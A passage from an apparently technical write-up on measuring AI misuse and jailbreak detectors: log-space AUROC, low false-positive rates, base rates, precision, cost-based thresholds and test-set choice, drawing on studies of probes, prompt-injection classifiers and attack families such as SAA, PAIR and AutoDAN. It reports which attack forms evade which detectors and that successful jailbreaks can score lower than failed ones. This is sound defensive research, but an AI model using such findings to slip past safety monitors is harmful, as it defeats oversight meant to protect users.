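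If the area is scaled so that a perfect detector has a value of 1, the formula is:

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ TPR(f) / f df, from f = a to f = b

Here a is 0.001, b is 0.1 and f is the FPR. The values are not comparable with ordinary AUC values. Random scores give about 0.02, and the normal model with an AUC of 0.95 gives about 0.51.

The post compares cheap ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons. The detectors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, disguised in various ways, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a model in earlier testing. The benchmark classifiers were separate language models of several sizes. The costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

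| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Log-space AUROC compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Main model with its last layer retrained | About 4% | Similar to the classifier that costs 25% |
| Probe with a running average | About 0.1% | Between the classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | About 3% | Between the classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
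| Probe that averages the whole prompt | About 0.1% | Below the classifier that costs 0.6% |

The probe with a running average scores each token, gives the newest token half the weight in the average, and returns the highest value of that average. A short dangerous passage in a long prompt can therefore raise the score, whereas averaging over the whole prompt would dilute the passage's effect.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the low-compute detectors to screen prompts, passing only suspicious ones to the largest classifier. Using the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first filter cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in log-space AUROC.

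False positive rates (FPRs) in the upper half of their range, from 1% to 10%, would be too high for blocking users directly. However, many of their harmless test prompts only looked dangerous, so they expected much lower FPRs in ordinary use. A more serious limit is that nobody had yet tried to defeat these detectors, because the human testers had attacked other ones. A prompt that fools the first filter never reaches the second, and the area under a curve from fixed test prompts cannot measure how easily an attacker could find such a prompt.

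### A change of order among prompt-injection detectors

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an application passes to a language model, such as an email to be summarised. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared its own detector with five existing ones on about 24,000 test inputs. "None" in this table means that no usable threshold reached the target false positive rate.

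| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% | None |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | None | None |
| PromptShield, small version | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | None |
| PromptShield, large version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

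Among the earlier detectors, PromptGuard had the highest AUC by a wide margin, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs. That holds at 1%, 0.5% and 0.05%, but PromptGuard catches more at 0.1%, so the choice between them depends on the exact FPR limit.

The normal model fits neither detector. At an FPR of 1%, their AUCs would give a TPR of 24% for PromptGuard, about twice the real figure, and 10% for InjecGuard, about half. The model also overestimates the TPR of the large version of PromptShield at the lowest FPRs. An AUC of 0.998 would give a TPR of 78% at an FPR of 0.05%, but the detector's actual TPR was 47.5%.

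PromptGuard's scores also show why some detectors have no usable threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Reducing the FPR to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988. When a detector scores so many inputs close to 1, the useful differences are in the fourth or fifth decimal place. If enough benign inputs score exactly 1, no threshold can separate them from the attacks.

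### Twelve attack families on four models

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). They reported results separately for each attack family and checked whether the actual false positive rate matched the rate the threshold was set to give. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) read a model's internal states. The fifth read only the text and flagged passages to which a language model assigns low probability. The tests used published attack prompts whose writers had not tried to evade these detectors.

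Thresholds were first set for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it was 11.6% on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. Other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, another collection from real users, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

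This happened because the Dolly prompts scored lower than what real users write. MTK and the probe also had some Dolly prompts among their reference examples, the labelled prompts they use to score new ones. The small number of Dolly prompts can't explain the result. Chance could have raised the FPR to about 9%, but most combinations were above that, and thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR.

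The extra false alarms had made detection look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged across attack families. When the threshold was set on real users' prompts instead, the FPR fell to 5.4% and the average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

This table gives MTK's AUC and TPR for every family with the thresholds from real users' prompts:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
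|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| nanoGCG | 0.914, 42.9% | 0.991, 95.2% | 0.978, 87.6% | 0.985, 92.2% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| IJP | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |
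| JailJudge | 0.895, 54.8% | 0.976, 87.6% | 0.918, 55.0% | 0.923, 51.2% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| TAP | 0.944, 80.0% | 0.975, 92.0% | 0.955, 82.0% | 0.946, 82.0% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | 0.949, 73.7% | 0.953, 68.4% | 0.913, 36.8% | 0.866, 52.6% |
| PAP (GPT-4) | 0.951, 68.2% | 0.958, 72.7% | 0.940, 59.1% | 0.867, 47.7% |
| PAP (Llama-2) | 0.916, 24.3% | 0.922, 40.5% | 0.860, 32.4% | 0.845, 27.0% |
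| Mean | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |
| Measured FPR | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

Most families have 500 prompts, but the three PAP families have between 19 and 44 each, so the TPRs for PAP are imprecise. On Llama-2, SAA and PAIR have nearly the same AUC, but MTK detects 11.4% of one and 76.8% of the other.

The SAA attacks on Llama-2 all get nearly the same score. If their scores were identical, an AUC of 0.942 would mean that the TPR jumped from zero to 100% at an FPR of 5.8%. The actual TPR rises almost as suddenly, between FPRs of 5.4% and 7.6%. The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, which might have explained the similar scores, so the researchers built 850 new prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of those on Llama-2, so the similarity comes from the form of the attack.

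Averages over all twelve families can also mislead. These are the results for the five detectors on Llama-3:

| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean TPR, 5% target | Mean TPR, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Improbable-text detector | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the highest AUC, but at the stricter target it does little better than the improbable-text detector, whose AUC is not much better than chance. The improbable-text detector caught every SAA prompt, and that family accounts for about half of its 16.0%. The probe's 41.6% was the highest average of any internal-state detector on any model at the 1% target. Some detectors were adapted from the published versions, so the results are not a fair ranking of the methods.

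Replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference examples with SAA-like ones and resetting the threshold raised its TPR for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both rates, from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families. The 43.8% differs from the 100% in the table above because the starting figures are averages over several reference sets. In 50 runs with different random settings, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average AUC changed relatively little.

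### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues call a missed attack family a ranking failure when the detector's scores don't separate the attacks from benign prompts. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 is an extreme case, with an AUC of 0.090 for SAA. Benign prompts usually scored higher than the attacks, so no sensible threshold would help. A miss is an operating-point failure when the attacks score higher than most benign prompts but still fall below the threshold, as with MTK and SAA on Llama-2.

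At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal-state detector and model had at least one family with 50 or more prompts, an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduced the number only to 9, so the pattern doesn't depend on one unusual family.

The two failures differ in degree. In an operating-point failure, some benign prompts still score higher than the attacks, and whether that matters depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. An operator who can accept an FPR of 8% can fix MTK's problem with SAA on Llama-2 by moving the threshold. If the limit is 1%, moving the threshold doesn't help, and MTK catches no SAA prompts, the same as HiddenDetect.

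Plotting TPR against FPR for each family shows which case applies. If the curve rises steeply just beyond the limit, a small change to the threshold or the scores could be enough. If it stays near the diagonal, the detector's scores provide no useful information about that family.

A detector can also miss its target FPR. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK caught most attacks, but only because it flagged up to five times as many real users as intended. A TPR at a nominal FPR of 5% therefore means little without the FPR measured on realistic traffic. That FPR can also change later, for example when the operator updates the underlying model.

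### What the AUC still does better

Low-FPR measures are noisier than the AUC, because the TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on a threshold set by the few highest benign scores. Akinrele and Gowda trained prompt-injection detectors on three random splits of the same data. Their simplest detector, based on word frequencies, had an average AUC of 0.896, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% averaged 27.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points. Each test set had only 40 benign prompts, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to 0.4 false positives.

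Averaging over a range of FPRs doesn't necessarily solve this. Robin and colleagues evaluated a clinical score for predicting poor outcomes in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. Its average TPR over FPRs from 0% to 10% was 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 50%. The interval for the TPR at an FPR of exactly 10% was only slightly wider, from 33% to 69%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUCs can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the chosen range.

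The choice of FPR can change which detector looks better. Jacob and colleagues trained versions of PromptShield on language models of several sizes. At an FPR of 1%, a version with 223 million parameters caught 70.7% of attacks and one with 751 million caught 55.6%. At an FPR of 0.05%, the smaller version caught 20.8% and the larger one 35.7%. The larger version also had the higher AUC, 0.985 against 0.971. Someone free to choose the FPR after seeing the results could report either version as better. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a similar case from McClish's work on CT scans, in which two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10% but not over the range from 0% to 10%.

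An evaluator can avoid this by setting the FPR before the test, at a level the operator can accept. If the test set is too small to measure the TPR at that FPR, the AUC can still give a rough idea of how well the detector separates harmful conversations from harmless ones.

Choosing the threshold on the test set can also make a detector look better than it is. The measured FPR then matches the target almost by construction, though the FPR on new users may be different. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds this way, and say that in retrospect they should have used separate validation data. The risk is greatest at the lowest rates. Even if all of their 24,000 test inputs had been benign, an FPR of 0.05% would have allowed only 12 false alarms, so a few unusual prompts could have moved the threshold. If the threshold is set on separate data, the measured FPR will differ somewhat from the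 target, depending partly on how many benign conversations were used to set the threshold. The evaluator can report this measured FPR beside the TPR.

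## Alarms when attacks are rare

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's TPR and FPR. Test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign inputs, but in live traffic, attacks may be one conversation in thousands.

### From error rates to precision

Write π for the prevalence. Attacks that the detector flags make up a share π × TPR of all inputs, and false alarms make up a share (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

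precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 attacks and the detector has a TPR of 95%. At an FPR of 1%, it flags 950 attacks and 9,990 benign conversations, so its precision is 950 / 10,940 = 8.7%. At an FPR of 0.1%, it flags only 999 benign conversations and its precision is 48.7%. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, finding the same 950 attacks takes about 910 hours at the 1% FPR and 160 hours at the 0.1% FPR.

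This table gives the precision for other combinations, all with a TPR of 95%:

| Prevalence | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. Catching more attacks hardly helps. With 1,000 attacks per million conversations and an FPR of 1%, a detector that caught every attack would still have a precision of only 9.1%.

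Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it, such as an alarm. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how well these systems perform. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he warned that the necessary false alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases.

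Using detectors in sequence eases the problem because each stage raises the prevalence of attacks for the next. The probe in Anthropic's production system passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage. If one exchange in 1,000 were an attack and the probe passed on 95% of attacks, the second stage would receive 55,000 of every million exchanges, including 950 attacks. The prevalence would rise from 0.1% to 1.7%. But the second stage's FPR is probably higher on these exchanges than on ordinary traffic, because the benign ones it receives are those the probe flagged.

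### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) as the threshold moves. For the detector with ten scores and an AUC of 0.84, the precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7 as the threshold drops past each of the five attacks. The average of these values, 0.85, is called the average precision, and it is a common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

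If a detector scores inputs at random, the inputs it flags contain the same share of attacks as the whole test set, whatever the threshold. This share, the prevalence, is therefore the baseline of the precision-recall curve. In a test set with ten negatives for each positive, the baseline is 0.09, compared with 0.5 in a balanced set (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*).

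The AUPRC of a real detector also depends on the mix of harmful and benign inputs. With 100 copies of each benign input, the ten-score detector's AUPRC falls from 0.85 to 0.42 and the baseline falls from 0.5 to 0.01, although the ROC curve doesn't change. Comparing AUPRCs from test sets with different mixes is therefore a poor way to judge which detector is better. An evaluator who has the scores can use the precision formula to recalculate both curves at the same prevalence.

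Joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines also gives wrong results. Suppose a detector catches 500 of 1,000 attacks with no false alarms at one threshold, and all 1,000 with 9,000 false alarms at a lower one. Its precision falls from 100% to 10%. Flagging everything above the higher threshold and a random half of the inputs between the two would catch about 750 attacks with 4,500 false alarms, a precision of 14%. A straight line between the two points would give 55%. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that some popular software lacks the correct calculation.

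### The dispute over which curve to use

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. They compare two sets of 20 cases in which a classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Its precision is 60% on the set with 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 33% on the set with 5 positives and 15 negatives. Both sets give the same point on the ROC plot, so a reader could easily miss how much less reliable the positive results are in the second set.

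In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that the AUPRC is a better measure than the AUC for comparing models whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of those, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited source argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, not that the area under it is a better way to choose a model.

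The mathematical part of their case starts from two formulas:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

Both averages use thresholds set at the attacks' scores, and the flag rate is the share of all inputs that score above the threshold. Dividing by the flag rate gives false alarms more weight at high thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs. McDermott and colleagues proved that when a harmless input ranks just above an attack, swapping the two raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top.

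The ten-score detector ranks a benign input at 0.80 just above an attack at 0.70, and another benign input at 0.50 just above an attack at 0.40. With 100 copies of each benign input, correcting either mistake for all the copies raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. Correcting the higher-scoring mistake raises the AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.61, while correcting the lower-scoring one raises it by less than 0.01.

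McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, and when missed positives are especially harmful. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives do far more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They add the fairness condition because the AUPRC can favour groups with more positives. In one simulation, 5% of cases in one group and 1% in the other were positive, and selecting changes by AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group but worsened it in the second. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew with the difference in prevalence. A harm detector could have the same problem if its test set pooled many cyberattacks with a few biological attacks.

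Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that an operator of a harm detector needs to know its precision. However, a precision-recall curve predicts precision in use only if the test set has the same proportion of attacks as live traffic. They say that test data should ideally have the class mix of the original population, which is usually unknown. On a test set that is half attacks, the AUPRC can look as reassuring as the AUC.

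### A near-perfect AUPRC with mostly false alarms

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a benchmark of about 40,000 prompts for testing prompt-injection detectors. They trained two language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, as detectors and tested them on 3,918 prompts, 53% of which were attacks. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Measure | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
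| AUPRC | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |
| Partial AUC, FPR below 10% | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| Precision, 90 benign to 10 attacks | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| Precision, 99 benign to 1 attack | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Precision, 999 benign to 1 attack | 7.0% | 3.8% |

DeBERTa has the higher AUPRC, but DistilBERT has the higher partial AUC, so Shire and Kim conclude that DistilBERT ranks prompts better at FPRs up to 10%. Their other figures make this doubtful. If DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, it must catch at least that many at every higher FPR, so its average TPR up to 10% must be at least 0.88. Shire and Kim don't explain how they scaled the partial AUC or which benign prompts they used for it, and either choice could explain the mismatch. DistilBERT's higher partial AUC is therefore weak evidence that choosing by AUPRC gives the wrong detector.

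The fall in precision is easier to check. Shire and Kim calculated precision from each detector's operating point, and all three values for DeBERTa imply a TPR about 75 times its FPR. With 999 benign prompts for each attack, DeBERTa would raise about 13 false alarms for every correct flag. DistilBERT would raise about 25, because its FPR is about twice as high.

Those calculations assume that live benign prompts resemble the ones in the test set. Shire and Kim also collected 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models from public datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts. If only one benign prompt in 20 were of this kind, the overall FPR would rise from 1.2% to about 2.7%, and more than half of the false alarms would come from these prompts.

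Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this. On a larger set that also included 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, one trained version of DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the prompts a score of at least 0.9. Adding 419 similar harmless examples to the training data reduced DeBERTa's FPR on the prompts written to resemble attacks from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its FPR on the prompts from public datasets fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

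### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

When attacks are rare, accuracy is almost entirely the share of benign inputs that the detector lets through. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has an accuracy of 99.0%, while a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9%. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's example, accuracy was 60% for both sets of cases, but only because the classifier was right about 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. If those two rates differ, accuracy changes with the proportion of positives.

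F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 ignores the benign inputs that the detector correctly lets through, so a detector that flags nothing doesn't score well. But F1 depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, because precision does. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 0.97 when half of the inputs are attacks and 0.16 when one in 1,000 is. On the PIDS-Bench test set, DeBERTa's F1 was 0.988.

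The threshold with the highest F1 also depends on the share of conversations that are attacks. The detector used earlier to introduce the trade-off between errors was evaluated at thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Its F1 is highest at 0.6 when 200 in 1,000 conversations are attacks, but at 0.8 when only one in 1,000 is. An operator who tunes the threshold on a balanced test set will therefore tend to set it too low for live traffic.

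Even when the proportion of attacks is fixed, very different thresholds can give nearly the same F1. Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 on separate validation data. Over DeBERTa's five training runs, this threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but F1 on the test set hardly varied. A detector that scores most inputs near 0 or 1 makes almost the same decisions at any threshold in between, so small random differences can determine which threshold has the highest F1.

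Related measures let the evaluator give more weight to recall (F2) or precision (F0.5). None of them uses an estimate of how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

### Choosing a threshold from stated costs

If the operator can state what each error costs, Hand's loss formula gives the expected cost per input. With the two costs written separately, it is:

expected cost = π × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

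This table shows the formula's results for the same detector on a million conversations with 1,000 attacks. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Threshold | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | 15,490 | 64,990 | 559,990 |
| 0.6 | 52,450 | 74,950 | 299,950 |
| 0.4 | 175,825 | 184,825 | 274,825 |
| 0.2 | 399,900 | 402,600 | 429,600 |

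If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator would do better to turn this detector off. The best threshold is 0.8 if a miss is 100 times as bad, and 0.4 if it is 1,000 times as bad.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as:

gain in TPR / increase in FPR > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile only if the TPR rises by more than about 10 times as much as the FPR. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the TPR by 30 percentage points and the FPR by 4, a ratio of 7.5, so it isn't worthwhile.

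A weight on an error rate reflects both how bad each error is and how common the prompts are on which it can occur. Kramár and colleagues gave the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the FNR. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, those weights still amount to treating each missed attack as about 100 times as bad as each false alarm.

When attacks are rare, the AUC can be a poor measure even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for such cases because the operator will choose a low threshold, so mistakes among low scores will matter most, regardless of class imbalance. But suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the scores follow the normal model with an AUC of 0.99. By the formula, the best threshold still has an FPR of only about 1%, with a TPR of 83%. At any much higher FPR, false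 alarms would cause most of the total harm because attacks are so rare. Most of the range that the AUC averages over is therefore irrelevant to this operator. The TPR at an FPR of 1% and the precision at the expected prevalence would be more useful.

Operators will rarely know the costs or the prevalence precisely. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe cost curves, which plot a normalised expected cost against a quantity that combines the two. People who disagree about either can find the part of the plot that matches their assumptions. Cost curves still assign every miss the same cost, which is wrong for universal jailbreaks.

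### What a flag rate on live traffic shows

On live traffic, an operator can count flags without knowing which of them are correct. The share of inputs that the detector flags is:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

The share of all traffic that a detector flags is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR. This share is therefore an upper limit on the FPR if the detector flags at least as large a share of attacks as of benign inputs, which any useful detector should do. The limit is close to the actual FPR when attacks are much rarer than flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early prototype of Anthropic's detectors refused about 44% of traffic. Even if 1% of that traffic had been attacks and the prototype had caught them all, its FPR would have been over 43%.

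A low flag rate leaves much more uncertain. Anthropic's later production system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. These are some of the possibilities:

| Attacks per million queries | TPR | Attacks flagged | False alarms | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 500 | 0.050% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 405 | 0.041% | 19% |
| 400 | 95% | 380 | 120 | 0.012% | 76% |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 460 | 0.046% | 8% |

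In every case the FPR is at most 0.05%, but the flag rate doesn't show whether the detector catches most attacks or hardly any.

Anthropic's post about this system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The underlying papers don't support either description. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all production queries that the system refused, so it may include correct refusals.

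The 0.38% is measured differently. Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the detectors on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, and the detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, the increase was not statistically significant. The rate is also per conversation rather than per query, and a conversation can contain many queries, which gives it more chances to trigger a refusal.

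In a closer comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, which means the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but testers found serious failures in them at a higher rate. A lower flag rate is not evidence that a detector has improved without some measure of the attacks it misses, because raising the threshold always lowers the flag rate.

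A low overall false alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

Reviewing a random sample of flags would give an estimate of precision and the number of false alarms, provided that reviewers can tell which flags are correct. Finding missed attacks is much harder. With 100 attacks per million queries and a TPR of 95%, the detector misses five attacks per million queries, so a reviewer would have to read an average of about 200,000 unflagged queries to find each one.

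## How the choice of test conversations changes the result

The AUC compares a detector's scores on attacks with its scores on benign inputs, so replacing either dataset can change the AUC even if the detector stays the same. An AUC of 0.95 therefore describes a detector on one pair of datasets.

The same is true of detection rates. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of harm detectors, tested many of them on several collections of harmful prompts. This table shows the share that three of them flagged:

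| Detector | The benchmark's own prompts | In-the-Wild collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model | 83.4% | 73.6% |
| LLM Guard | 55.7% | 72.0% |
| PIGuard, a text classifier for prompt injection | 53.5% | 91.8% |

GPT-5.4 does far better than PIGuard on the first collection but far worse on the second. False alarm rates vary too, with LLM Guard flagging 31.0% of the benign prompts in the WildJailbreak collection and 56.6% of the benchmark's own benign prompts. It flagged the benchmark's own harmful prompts about as often, so its decisions on the benchmark's prompts were no better than chance.

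### What counts as an attack

Researchers may count an input as an attack because of how the user phrases it, what the user wants, or what the model answers. These criteria often disagree:

| Input | Attack phrasing | Harmful request | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about making a bomb, refused | No | Yes | No |
| Hot chocolate recipe requested in an attack template | Yes | No | No |
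| Bomb question in an attack template, refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bomb question in an attack template, answered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that varies a request's phrasing and harmfulness separately. A post of the same name by its team at the research centre CeSIA describes 990 direct questions, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and over 5,000 versions rewritten as attacks. Most of the specialised detectors were better at recognising the phrasing of familiar attacks than at recognising harm. Some flagged anything in an attack template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. But LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. General-purpose language models did better when the team asked them whether a prompt was harmful.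 The team ran these tests in early 2025, so the results may not hold for current products.

The benchmark's overall score would only partly reflect this weakness. It gives 25% of the weight to detecting harmful prompts rewritten as attacks, 25% to detecting direct harmful prompts, and 50% to the FPR on direct benign prompts. The team left out harmless questions in attack templates because it considered them ambiguous. If the last part is one minus the FPR, a detector that flags every attack template and nothing else scores 0.25 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.75, the same as a detector that catches 75% of both kinds of harmful prompt with an FPR of 25%.

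Whether missing a plain harmful question is an error depends on the detector's purpose. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for a detector that developers can add to their applications, defines the target as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, not harmful content in general. A detector that lets a plain question about bombs through is correct under that definition, but the BELLS definition counts it as a miss.

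Counting only successful attacks can change the result even more. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a score computed from the internal states of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model. The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each written both plainly and in an attack template. The templates raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. They also reduced how well the score separated harmful requests from benign ones, with the AUC falling from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good.

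Luo and colleagues then used the same scores to compare the 27 attacks that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUC was 0.220, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.109 to 0.343, so successful attacks usually scored lower than failed ones. They set a threshold for an FPR of 5%, which gave a measured FPR of 5.7%:

| | Failed attacks | Successful attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 (42.5%) | 4 (14.8%) | 35 |
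| Let through | 42 | 23 | 65 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Counting every harmful request as a positive would give a TPR of 35%, but the detector stopped only 15% of the attacks that would have worked without it. It still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that an attack template may weaken the internal signs of harm that the score measures, while separately making the model more likely to comply.

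Differences between attack families don't fully explain the reversal, since the AUC after adjustment for family was 0.333, still clearly below 0.5. But the reversal doesn't occur with every detector. Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.507 for success on the same prompts. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in one test, which used an attack called DrAttack on the Mistral-7B model. Llama Guard flagged 78% of the prompts that succeeded and 42% of those that failed.

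Success also depends on the model under attack and the judge that labels the answer. The same 100 prompts drew 27 harmful answers from Llama, 70 from a Mistral model and 10 from a Qwen model. A second automated judge labeled only 14 of Llama's answers as harmful. To measure how much harm a detector prevents, an evaluator therefore needs answers from the model that the detector protects, and new labels whenever that model changes. Intent is a better label if the operator also wants to act on failed attempts, for example by suspending accounts.

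### Which benign inputs the test includes

A detector can look good because the benign inputs are easy to classify. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues found that real users' prompts caused far more false alarms than curated instructions. Safe prompts on dangerous subjects are a harder test, because a detector can't rely on the subject to tell them from attacks.

Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful prompts with 417 benign prompts on the same topics. The counterpart of a request for a tutorial on making a bomb is a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. These are the results for plain prompts, without attack phrasing:

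| Detector | TPR | FPR |
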